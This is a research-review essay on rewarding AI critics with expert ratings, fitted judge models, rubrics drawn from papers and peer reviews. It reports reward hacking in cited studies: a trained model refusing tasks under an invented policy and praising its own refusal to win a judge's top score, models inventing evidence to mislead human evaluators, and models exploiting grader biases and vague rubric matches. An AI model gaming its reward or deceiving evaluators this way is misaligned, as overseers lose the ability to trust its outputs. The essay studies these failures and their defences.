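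Perspectivism also has difficulty with the Aunt Dahlia argument. A reader who rates the bad objection 0.9 has misread a premise, and a dataset gains nothing by preserving that score as a point of view. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate mistakes from legitimate differences. LMCA's 52-objection test partly does this, since disagreements that disappear when a rater looks again were probably mistakes, and those that remain after eight hours of discussion are more likely to be real differences. The early version of LMCA kept the ratings from before and after discussion, so anyone with access can separate the two for the objections that several people rated.

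Even when a dataset keeps dissenters' ratings, models may still fail to learn from them. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested methods that predict how each rater will score a text in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). The predictions were generally better for raters who tended to agree with others. Raters who had scored more texts were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more scores from a dissenter may not fix the problem.

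A trainer still needs to combine several ratings into one reward. The four ratings of the objection about freedom average 0.63, and the four for the objection about housing average 0.42. Using the average as the reward would teach the critic to satisfy the majority of the panel. Using the lowest rating, 0.35 and 0.13 in these cases, would make it harder for the critic to gain reward from an objection with a flaw that one rater missed. It would also discourage objections that depend on a contested intuition, such as the trolley problem.

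## A judge model trained on the expert ratings

There will be too few expert scores to reward every objection in a training run. The usual solution is to fit a model to the existing ratings and use its scores to reward the critic. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) did the first step with LMCA, fitting Qwen 3.6-27B to the expert ratings and testing it on objections it had not seen in training. It left training a critic against this judge for later.

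### One digit in one forward pass

LMCA normally has a model reason in writing about an objection before scoring it, and averages several attempts because the scores vary. This is slow. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses LMCA as a test and not as a reward, first allowed 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per rating, but most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses reached that limit before the reasoning was finished. The researchers then allowed 4,096 tokens and rated 324 objections instead of 747. A training run needs many times that number of ratings.

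Training a judge on written reasoning is also hard, because it requires good human reasoning for each rating. LMCA's raters left few comments, and writing out reasoning takes an expert much more effort than giving a score.

The August experiment therefore skips the reasoning and prompts the model for a single digit from 0 to 9. In one forward pass (a single run through its network), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The experiment takes the probabilities of the ten digits, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the average of the digits, weighted by probability, as the score. If the model puts 50% on 7, 30% on 6 and 20% on 2, the score is 3.5 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 5.7. The same objection always gets the same score, and the score can take many more than ten values.

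A small test measured how skipping written reasoning affects a judge's error before any fitting. It used LMCA's weighted pairwise ranking error, where lower is better. Without reasoning, Qwen's error rose 9%, from 0.0997 to 0.1082, and the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, rose 30%, from 0.0501 to 0.0651. (Opus's token probabilities are not available, so its score without reasoning was the average of eight answers from 0 to 99, with extended thinking turned off.) With only two models this could be chance, but skipping the reasoning may increase error more for better judges.

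### Why the target is a bell curve

Training leaves Qwen's weights unchanged and fits a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The obvious training target is the expert's rating. If the expert gave 0.5, which is 4.5 on the digit scale, training could push the model's average digit towards 4.5.

Very different answers can have the same average. A model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 averages 4.5, and so does one that splits it evenly between 0 and 9. The second model treats a middling objection as either worthless or perfect, but if the expert's rating was 4.5, its error is zero and training doesn't correct it. Training only on the nearest digit would avoid this. But if the expert's rating was 7, it would penalise a model that puts all its probability on 6 as heavily as one that puts it all on 0, even though two experts can easily differ by one step.

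The experiment instead gives the model a target for all ten digits, in the shape of a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the expert's rating. If m is the rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target probability of digit k is proportional to

exp(−(k − m)² / 2σ²).

With m = 7 and σ = 1, the target is about 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and 5% each on 5 and 9. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities, which is lowest when the two match. With this target, the loss is small for a near miss and large for a split between 0 and 9.

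### What the fitting improved

The experiment used five splits of the rated objections into training and test sets, with three epochs, or passes through the training set, on each. The fitted judge had a lower ranking error than the base model on all five test sets. It closed about half of the gap between base Qwen and Opus 4.8, which reasoned in writing three times per objection, and often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training lowered the error even with a set of only 343 objections, so the base model could probably already tell many good objections from bad ones and needed the ratings mainly to learn what to look for.

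Most of the improvement came from bad objections. On one test set, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* separately analyzed "junk" objections, defined as those the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Junk objections | Number | Base model's average score | Base model gave 0.9 or more | Fitted judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

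The base model may have rated model-written text too highly because it was fluent and confident, or LMCA's selection of hard cases may have raised the model's error. Neither explains all of the error, though, because the base model also gave human-written junk an average score of 0.62.

The last column is the most encouraging result in the experiment for a critic's reward. If acceptance means a score of 0.9, q, the chance that the judge accepts a spurious objection, fell from 29% to near zero for model-written junk. The judge accepted 0 of 58 such objections, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

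But the trainer also needs p, the chance that the judge accepts a sound objection, because a judge that simply scored everything lower would have the same last column. The bell curve can lower scores at the top of the scale. There are no digits above 9, so the target for a perfect objection spreads only downward. Its average is 8.5 with σ = 1, or 0.94 of the maximum, and 7.7 with σ = 2, or 0.86. With σ = 2, a judge that matched its targets exactly would never give anything a score of 0.9. The lower ranking error shows that the fitted judge did more than lower every score equally, since that would leave the order unchanged. Before using the judge as a reward, a trainer would still have to choose a new cutoff and measure p and q there.

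### Paraphrases and translations

The judge also rated reworded versions of the objections, to test whether it had merely learned to recognise who wrote each one. The trained judge kept its advantage over the base model, and it gave each reworded objection almost the same score as the original.

Rewording had almost no effect on the judge's scores, so it is unlikely that the judge had simply memorised phrases typical of weak objections. However, stable scores don't show that a judge is accurate. The base model's scores were also nearly unaffected by rewording, and it gave junk an average of 0.72.

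Rewording also leaves many superficial features in place, usually including an objection's length and the number of points it makes. A judge that had learned to reward length, which often goes with quality in LMCA, would therefore pass this test.

Translation into Mandarin changes more, since no English phrasing survives it. The results were mixed, and on two of the five splits the fitted judge did worse than the base model. A longer run on one split suggests that the training had stopped too early:

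| Length of training | Ranking error in English | Ranking error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

After twelve epochs the error had roughly halved in both languages, although this run trained on only 262 objections and kept the rest for validation. By then the judge reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, including whatever noise they contain. It also got better on new examples, although memorising to that extent often makes a model worse on them. This result comes from one split out of five, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

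Both tests change the style of an objection and keep its content. A test that kept the style and changed the content would be more informative, because a judge that relies on style would give a good objection and a bad one the same score. The two Aunt Dahlia objections come close to this. They open almost identically and differ mainly in which premise they dispute. A few hundred such pairs, with expert ratings of both objections, would show much more directly whether the judge's scores depend on the quality of the argument.

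### Rating by example

A trainer can also get ratings from a judge without changing its weights. Cooper and colleagues describe the method in their announcement of the 2026 version of LMCA. It starts with a position and three objections that experts have already rated. One model writes a fourth objection, and a second model rates it using the rubric, with the three rated objections as examples. Cooper and colleagues call these ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figure. They hope to use the method to measure how well models argue, which their index does not yet cover.

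Putting rated examples in the prompt works with any model that can read a long prompt, including the strongest commercial ones, whose weights outsiders cannot train. At ten minutes per rating, experts can rate three examples in half an hour, and the judge can then score any number of objections to that position. The fitted judge, however, needs no examples for a new position, and its single forward pass takes much less compute than having a large model read several rated arguments and reason about them.

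The rated examples help the judge most when a new objection resembles one of them. If the experts rated Objection A to the monitoring proposal highly and Objection B poorly, a judge that sees both ratings can probably recognise a rewritten Objection B. If the critic finds a flaw that nobody had thought of, the examples show how generous the experts are but help little in judging whether the point is right. The judge would therefore be least reliable on new flaws, which are much of what a developer wants from a critic.

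### Training a model against a judge

Neither kind of judge has been tested on a critic trained to maximize its scores, though researchers already train critics on judges' scores. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trains critics for writing tasks, and one of its rewards is the average of a judge's scores for whether a critique is specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive. A false objection can score well on several of these criteria.

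The best evidence on what such training does comes from general instruction-following. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also had no answer key, so they treated the scores of a "gold-standard" judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. This judge has the role that the experts have for LMCA. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict about 164,000 of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 9. Then they used RL to train three other models to get high scores from the small judges, and scored the results with the gold judge.

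Some of the small judges gave a digit straight away. The reward was the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as in the LMCA experiment. Every model trained against one of these judges reward hacked. Its score from the small judge rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while its score from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point did not help, and neither did giving the small judge a rubric written by the gold judge.

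Other small judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before they scored. The gold judge's scores for models trained against the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions kept rising, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, added a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and made up a policy forbidding this request. The gold judge gave this a 9. The model did the same in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

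The judge already had instructions to look for text designed to win a high score and to rate such text as very poor. Rewording the instructions further did not help. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares two models' answers. There the small model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5, so the scores alone would have wrongly suggested that it was one of the best writers available.

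The judge for LMCA resembles the judges that gave a digit without reasoning first, and it has far fewer ratings to learn from, so I expect a critic to find its weaknesses fairly quickly. A low error on a fixed test set is little reassurance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 against 0.859), yet the gold scores collapsed for the models trained against the larger judge, not the smaller one.

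Making the LMCA judge reason might delay the problem, but LMCA has many scores and little reasoning to train it on. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without its reasoning, the models trained against those judges collapsed as before. *EnGRICH* (2026) suggests a way to get more use out of a small number of comments. It extracts general criteria from critiques that people wrote to explain their verdicts, and uses those criteria to guide a judge's reasoning on examples that have only a verdict. It reports improvements on seven benchmarks for reward models and in training against the resulting judge. If LMCA's raters wrote two sentences of explanation for a few hundred objections, a trainer could try this on LMCA. Adding an opponent that argues against the trained model might also help. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward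 Hacking in RLAIF* that this reduces the hacking of a judge model.

### Which weakness the critic finds first

A trainer who expects reward hacking needs to know which of the judge's errors to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the best choice is often not the kind of bad objection that the judge accepts at the highest rate. They worked on maths problems, where judge models compare an answer with a reference solution and sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of nonsense, they calculated its "exposure" by multiplying how often the model produced it before RL by how often the judge accepted it.

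In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of them. This is because RL can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally.

The invented critic from earlier made 60% of its bluffs in a plain style and 40% in a confident one. The judge accepted 10% of the plain bluffs and 60% of the confident ones, so out of 100 bluffs, the critic earned a reward for 6 plain ones and 24 confident ones. The confident style therefore has four times the exposure and should take over first. If the judge accepted a third style 90% of the time, that style would be its worst weakness. But if the style made up only 1% of the bluffs, it would earn less than one reward per 100 bluffs, and the critic would probably find it late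 or not at all.

The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges in the study, the one with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the one with 0.933 in only one. Blocking a single pattern by rule did not prevent exploitation either. In all four runs where Lyu and colleagues tried this, the model exploited another pattern instead, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which one.

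Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The trainer compares eight answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, a nonsense answer that the judge accepts is often the only one that receives any reward, so training strongly reinforces it. For a critic, the hardest texts are the sound ones. Eight objections to a good argument may all be spurious, and if the judge accepts one of them, training strongly reinforces it. Including many well-argued positions to teach the critic restraint could therefore make it learn to bluff faster.

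These results involve crude patterns that the model almost never produced by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning. Models already write spurious objections all the time, so a critic would often produce any kind that its judge tends to accept from the start of training. A trainer could estimate how often in advance by collecting a few hundred objections from the untrained critic and having experts rate the ones that the judge scores highly.

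### Whether the experts would notice

This assumes that the experts can recognise a bad objection when the judge can't. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a person could see at a glance that the model had refused to write the essay. A critic trained against a judge fitted to human ratings may learn to exploit the judge in subtler ways that the experts also miss, because the judge has probably learned some of the raters' weaknesses.

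*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this in 2024 with human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model trained on human judgements of such arguments, similar to a judge trained on LMCA. The people who made those judgements had no time limit. Thirty-five other evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In a programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, to imitate how people check code. Ten students then had ten minutes to evaluate each program.

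The table shows how often the evaluators accepted a wrong answer before and after the RL training. It includes a version of the first task in which the reward came from a model of general user preferences.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward fitted to general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
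| Programming, reward for passing simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators had not become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs.

The methods the trained models used to mislead people would also work very well for a critic of arguments. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards it invented more convincing evidence, stayed consistent and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The programs the models wrote also became harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed.

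LMCA's raters have some advantages over these evaluators, since they know the subject, follow a detailed rubric and can take longer over a short text. But the evaluators could look up a quotation in the passage or run the program, and a rater judging an objection to a theory of free will can do neither. If a critic learned to mislead LMCA's raters, their scores would go up and the critic would seem to have improved, because there would be no correct answers to show otherwise.

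A trainer could have two experts rate a sample of the critic's highest-scoring objections at intervals during training. One expert would work at normal speed, and the other would have several hours and could argue with the author of the position being criticized. If the gap between their scores widened as training went on, the critic would probably be learning to write objections that seem good only on a quick reading.

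## Rubrics drawn from published papers

A judge's task would be easier if it could compare each objection with a list prepared in advance. LMCA's rubric instead describes how to score any objection to any position. A list for one particular text has to come from somebody who knows its subject, and published papers contain much of that knowledge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) at Meta turned thousands of papers into such lists. They used the lists to train a model to write research plans, not to criticise them, so the study leaves open how well this kind of reward would work for critics.

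### From a paper to a rubric

A finished paper solves a problem that its authors once faced. Goel and colleagues had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, read each paper and pick out up to three new ideas or ways of reasoning. For each idea it then wrote:

- a research goal, which describes the authors' original problem and its constraints without hinting at the solution
- 15 rubric items, each naming a feature that any good plan for this goal must have
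- a reference solution, which summarises what the authors actually did

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cut the 15 items to 10 by removing trivial, ambiguous and overlapping ones. It also scored each goal, rubric and reference solution, and the team kept the best-scoring set from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from papers at two machine learning conferences. The team built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects, including physics and economics.

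### A grader that knows more than the writer

The model that writes the plan receives only the goal. The grader also receives the rubric and the reference solution, which researchers call privileged information. In this study, the grader was a frozen copy of the writer, Qwen3-30B, from before training. The same model can usefully grade its own plans because a missing stopping rule, for example, is much easier to notice when a rubric item mentions stopping rules.

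The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, which makes it less lenient. It then takes each rubric item, finds the part of the plan that deals with it, and checks that part against seven general guidelines. For example, the part must explain how to do what it promises, have no overlooked flaws and cost no more than necessary. The plan gets credit for an item only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

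(items satisfied ÷ all items) − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. Without a limit, plans grew much longer in early experiments, since a longer plan can touch on more items.

The trainer compares the rewards of eight plans for each goal. A plan that satisfies four of the ten items earns 0.4, while one that satisfies all ten but is 800 words long earns 0.

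Training with both the specific items and the general guidelines worked better than training with either alone. In tests on a smaller model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the untrained model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the items. This rose to 19.8% after training with only the specific items, 20.9% with only the guidelines, and 29.7% with both.

### One goal and its ten items

One of the goals is to develop an automated method for improving the documentation of software tools, based on language models' own experience with the tools. Models learn to use these tools by reading documentation that people wrote for other people, and this documentation is often incomplete or wrong.

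The untrained Qwen3-30B proposed logging every use of a tool and comparing the logs with the documentation. Another model would then draft corrections and test them before publication. Three stronger models graded this plan:

| Rubric item (shortened) | Stated in the goal? | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works without manual effort | Yes | Met | Not met | Not met |
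| 2. Updates repeatedly from models' use of the tools | Yes | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Fixes inconsistencies, gaps and errors | Yes | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 4. Handles many tools without much more computing | Yes | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 5. Keeps up as the tools change | Yes | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Learns by trial and error | No | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 7. Explores a wide variety of uses | No | Not met | Not met | Not met |
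| 8. Stops revising once successive versions agree | No | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 9. Handles complex combinations of settings | No | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 10. Works for different language models | No | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The plan earned credit only for requirements stated in the goal, not for the five hidden ones, which came from the researchers' experience with the problem.

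The graders disagreed about item 1. The plan is described as needing no human annotation, but one of its components is a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5 and Gemini identified the contradiction, but Claude did not.

Item 8 has a different problem, which is that it accepts only one stopping rule. The plan must stop revising when two successive versions of the documentation agree, so a plan that stopped when the models' success rate levelled off would fail, though it might work just as well. The prompt for writing rubrics warned against testing minor details of the authors' solution, but a model that reads only one paper can easily mistake the authors' choice for a requirement.

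### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. Its plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

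When all three experts agreed, the trained model won on 31 goals and lost on 2. This adds little to the 70% figure. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, the expected result would be about 34 wins and 3 losses. The experts therefore favoured the trained model overall without agreeing much about particular goals.

They thought the trained model's plans met the requirements better (77%) and were sounder (73%). But they found them somewhat harder to carry out, and preferred the trained model on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons. The grader did not penalise unnecessary complexity, so the plans became more complicated.

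The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, but they were not asked whether the rubrics were missing anything. Missing items would matter more for a critic than for a writer of plans, who can learn a lot from an incomplete list of good features.

Outside machine learning, the only evidence comes from model graders. The table below gives the three graders' average scores on the full test sets and how often each grader chose the trained model's plan in a direct comparison without the rubric.

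| Field | Items satisfied, untrained | Items satisfied, trained on this field | GPT-5 prefers trained | Gemini prefers trained | Claude prefers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 62% | 80% | 52% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 27.3% | 30.6% | 56% | 65% | 29% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 61% | 69% | 29% |

The rubric scores rose by 12% to 23% in relative terms. Training on medical papers also improved plans in the other two fields, so the model had probably learned some general habits of good planning. But outside machine learning, Claude usually preferred the untrained model's plans, even though it judged that the trained model's plans met more rubric items. In machine learning, Claude's preferences matched the experts' majority only half the time, while GPT-5's matched it 75% of the time. Claude may therefore be the worse judge, though no expert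 compared the plans in the other fields.

### A hidden list of weaknesses

Training a critic this way requires a list of a proposal's real weaknesses. The critic sees the proposal but not the list, and a grader checks which of the critic's objections match items on the list.

The plans in this study can supply such lists with little extra work. All three graders found that the documentation plan failed items 4 and 6 to 10, so a trainer could use these six failures as its list of weaknesses. The critic would earn credit for objecting, for instance, that the method learns only from past uses of a tool and never tries new ones (item 7). A list could also come from reviewers' comments on a paper.

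However, graders and experts disagree widely about which items a plan fails. The experts marked 74% of the items as satisfied in the untrained model's machine learning plans, while GPT-5 marked 18%. A list based on GPT-5's verdicts would contain about eight weaknesses per plan, and the experts would recognise fewer than three of them. The experts were lenient, often accepting an item that the plan addressed imperfectly, so the right number of weaknesses is probably in between. A critic trained on GPT-5's list would still learn to raise many complaints that experts consider unimportant.

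### Valid objections that match nothing

GPT-5 also found that the documentation plan records information about users without protecting their privacy. This is a reasonable objection, but none of the ten items mentions privacy, so a critic would get no reward for raising it.

The trainer cannot easily distinguish this objection from a spurious one, because neither matches the list. This becomes a serious problem when the trainer tries to discourage long lists of guesses. Suppose the critic earns 1/6 for each of the six weaknesses it finds and loses 0.1 for each objection that matches nothing. An objection then raises the critic's expected reward only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of matching. The penalty deters guessing, but the critic also loses 0.1 for the privacy objection, so training teaches it to leave such points out.

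If the list is incomplete, the critic learns to predict what the list's author would have thought of. This helps it catch common mistakes in experimental design, but helps much less with finding new flaws.

### Vague objections that match too much

The opposite error is to credit an objection that only resembles one on the list. Suppose the hidden list for the monitoring proposal contains Objection A, that the penalty falls only on plans the monitor catches, so the flag rate can fall while the deception continues. The critic writes, "The model may find ways around the monitor." This applies to almost any monitoring scheme and doesn't explain why the penalty would make the problem worse or why the developer would fail to notice. A careless grader would accept it as a match. It might even accept Objection B, which is also about the monitor missing things, and give a spurious objection the credit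 meant for a sound one.

A long list makes this error more likely, because the grader compares each objection with every item. If the grader wrongly declares a match for 5% of non-matching pairs, and its errors are independent, a spurious objection has a 40% chance of being matched to at least one of ten items (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so q is 0.4. Real errors are not independent, but a vague objection probably has an even higher chance of a false match, since it resembles several items at once.

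Graders do make this kind of mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) analysed 53,447 cases from medical and scientific question answering in which a grader credited a rubric item that three stronger models all rejected. In 33% of the cases, the item had two parts and the answer contained only one. In 21%, the answer only addressed the right topic, and in 18%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. A critic could exploit all three mistakes with vague hints, as it could with LMCA's raters.

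### How models exploit rubrics

Training with a weak grader makes these errors more frequent. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and checked the model's answers every 25 steps. They looked at the rubric items that the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that the three stronger models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

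The co-scientist study had a milder version of the same problem. After about 120 training steps, the plans' scores from the grader used in training kept rising, but Claude's scores no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They needed a stronger grader to see when to stop, which a laboratory training its most capable model would not have.

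A perfect grader would not be enough either, because the rubric can leave things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare answers from the model trained with the strong medical grader with answers from the untrained model. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they were not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. In the rubrics, 90% of the weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

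A list of weaknesses would be even more one-sided, because every item rewards the critic for mentioning something and none penalises a false claim. The trainer would have to add that penalty separately, and would again need a judge who can recognise a false objection.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which biases a model exploits early. They added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and recorded when the trained model began to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Models exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training made the feature more common. A critic's good objections often have features of this kind, such as quoting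 the proposal or naming a specific step, which are also easy to add to bad objections.

Rewarding self-praise can leave a model worse than it was before training. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Which defences helped

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, using a stronger grader helped most, reducing wrong credits to about a seventh. They also found a way to decide when to stop training without an outside grader. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This drop in probability shrank as the model learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak grader, the drop stopped shrinking when the answers stopped improving,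 within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models rated them best. A trainer could apply the same test to a critic by putting the hidden list in its prompt and then removing it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly ignored some rubric items at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one item would not always increase the reward. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with a weak grader and measured quality with a stronger one. The table shows the stronger grader's average scores late in training for models with 8 billion parameters.

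| Items ignored at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Ignoring half the items slowed the decline in science but did not prevent it. Scores fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 when the trainer used every item. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the items was slightly worse than ignoring none. Another method, which gives more weight to the items that best separate the current answers, scored 27.0% in medicine, also worse than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method concentrates training on the items the model is already learning to exploit.

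Ignoring items at random adds the most noise to the reward for an answer whose advantage depends on a single item, as Yang and colleagues point out. A critic that finds one decisive flaw, like Objection A, would earn nothing whenever the trainer ignored the item for that flaw, while a critic that matched five minor items would still earn part of its reward.

The trainer can also rewrite the rubric as the model changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared the current model's answers with a reference model's and derived new criteria from the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. One reason to update is that an old item can't distinguish between sampled answers once they all satisfy it. *RARE* (2026) tested a single update by continuing training from the same point, once with the old rubric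 and once with the revised one. After 20 more steps, the revised rubric had produced higher scores in all three video styles tested.

More specific rubric items should make vague matches harder. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), where the rubrics changed along with the model, the share of criteria that were bare labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. But those values came from tasks such as maths problems, and a weakness in an argument can seldom be stated as a value.

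*MetaRubric* (2026) checks more directly by deleting the text that should have earned the credit and regrading the answer. Sometimes the credit remains, which means the grader was responding to something else. A trainer could likewise delete the sentence in an objection that explains why the flaw matters. If the grader still finds a match, it has probably matched only the topic.

None of these methods adds valid objections missing from the original list. Comparing an old critic with a new one may show that the new one has become vaguer, but someone still has to judge whether an unfamiliar objection is sound. Experts could judge a sample of the objections that match nothing on the list and add the sound ones. At ten minutes each, 500 objections would take about 83 hours, roughly a third of the time spent comparing plans in the co-scientist study.

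## Peer reviews and experiment results as rewards

Experts write thousands of objections to research papers every year when they review conference submissions. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews and scores, so a trainer can use them without paying any experts. Some research ideas are also tested later, and the results show whether they worked. These results are facts rather than opinions, but they exist only for ideas that somebody can run and measure, whereas reviews cover almost any kind of paper.

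### Rewarding agreement with reviewers

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write a review of a paper and rate the paper from 1 to 10. They used about 17,900 papers, most of them from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The reward is

R = 0.5 R_rule + 0.5 R_judge.

The main part of R_rule is exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²), where s is the average of the human reviewers' ratings and ŝ is the model's rating. It equals 1 when the two ratings match and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The model loses some of this reward if it leaves out a required part of the review. For R_judge, a judge model compares the review with a reference, such as a summary of the human reviews. R_judge is 1 if the judge picks the model's review and 0 if it picks the reference.

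The table compares the result with other models on 472 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. The last two columns show scores from 1 to 5 that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the reviews.

| Model | Mean squared error of rating | Rank correlation with human ratings | Correctness of claims | Analytical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-7B, trained without RL | 3.45 | 0.54 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
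| ReviewRL before RL | 2.83 | 0.34 | 4.18 | 3.99 |
| ReviewRL after RL | 2.59 | 0.63 | 4.52 | 4.18 |

When Zeng and colleagues trained with R_rule alone, the reviews did not improve. Correctness stayed at 4.17 and analytical depth at 3.96. Learning to predict the reviewers' ratings evidently did not teach the model to write better objections, just as a critic of proofs can predict the right grade while citing errors that don't exist. The improvement came from the judge model's reward, which has the same weaknesses as any other judge's. No person rated the reviews, so the higher correctness score rests only on Llama's ratings.

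A model can also usually earn a high reward for its ratings by giving every paper a 6, because many papers have an average rating between 5 and 6. If σ is 1, a rating of 6 earns 0.88 on a paper with an average of 5.5. Models that started RL without first learning from example reviews ended up giving ratings of about 6. Zeng and colleagues prevented this by training on example reviews first and by showing the model more papers with very high or very low ratings.

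A newer system, *ProReviewer* (2026), weights its judge model's assessment of the content twice as heavily as agreement with human scores in the last phase of training. It also matches each review to the version of the paper the reviewer read, because authors can revise ICLR papers during review. Without this step, a trainer could reward a critic for an objection the authors had already addressed.

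### Learning the reviewers' habits

Another approach is to reward the features that good reviews are supposed to have. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) used a classifier to label each sentence of a review with features such as criticism, praise, examples and suggestions. The reward is a weighted sum of the shares of sentences with each of eight features and a METEOR score, which measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. The researchers took their training data from roughly the best tenth, by their own measure, of 16,800 reviews of ICLR papers.

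They trained one model with equal weights and another with weights fitted to people's votes between pairs of reviews. In the fitted version, word overlap got 8.67 of a total weight of 9, suggestions got 0.16, and remarks on the paper's importance got 0.11. Criticism got 0.01, the minimum the researchers added to keep every feature in the reward. They suspect that people see criticism as negative. But the votes are weak evidence that people dislike criticism, because the fitted weights predicted the votes only moderately well and another fitting method gave criticism a weight of about 1.4.

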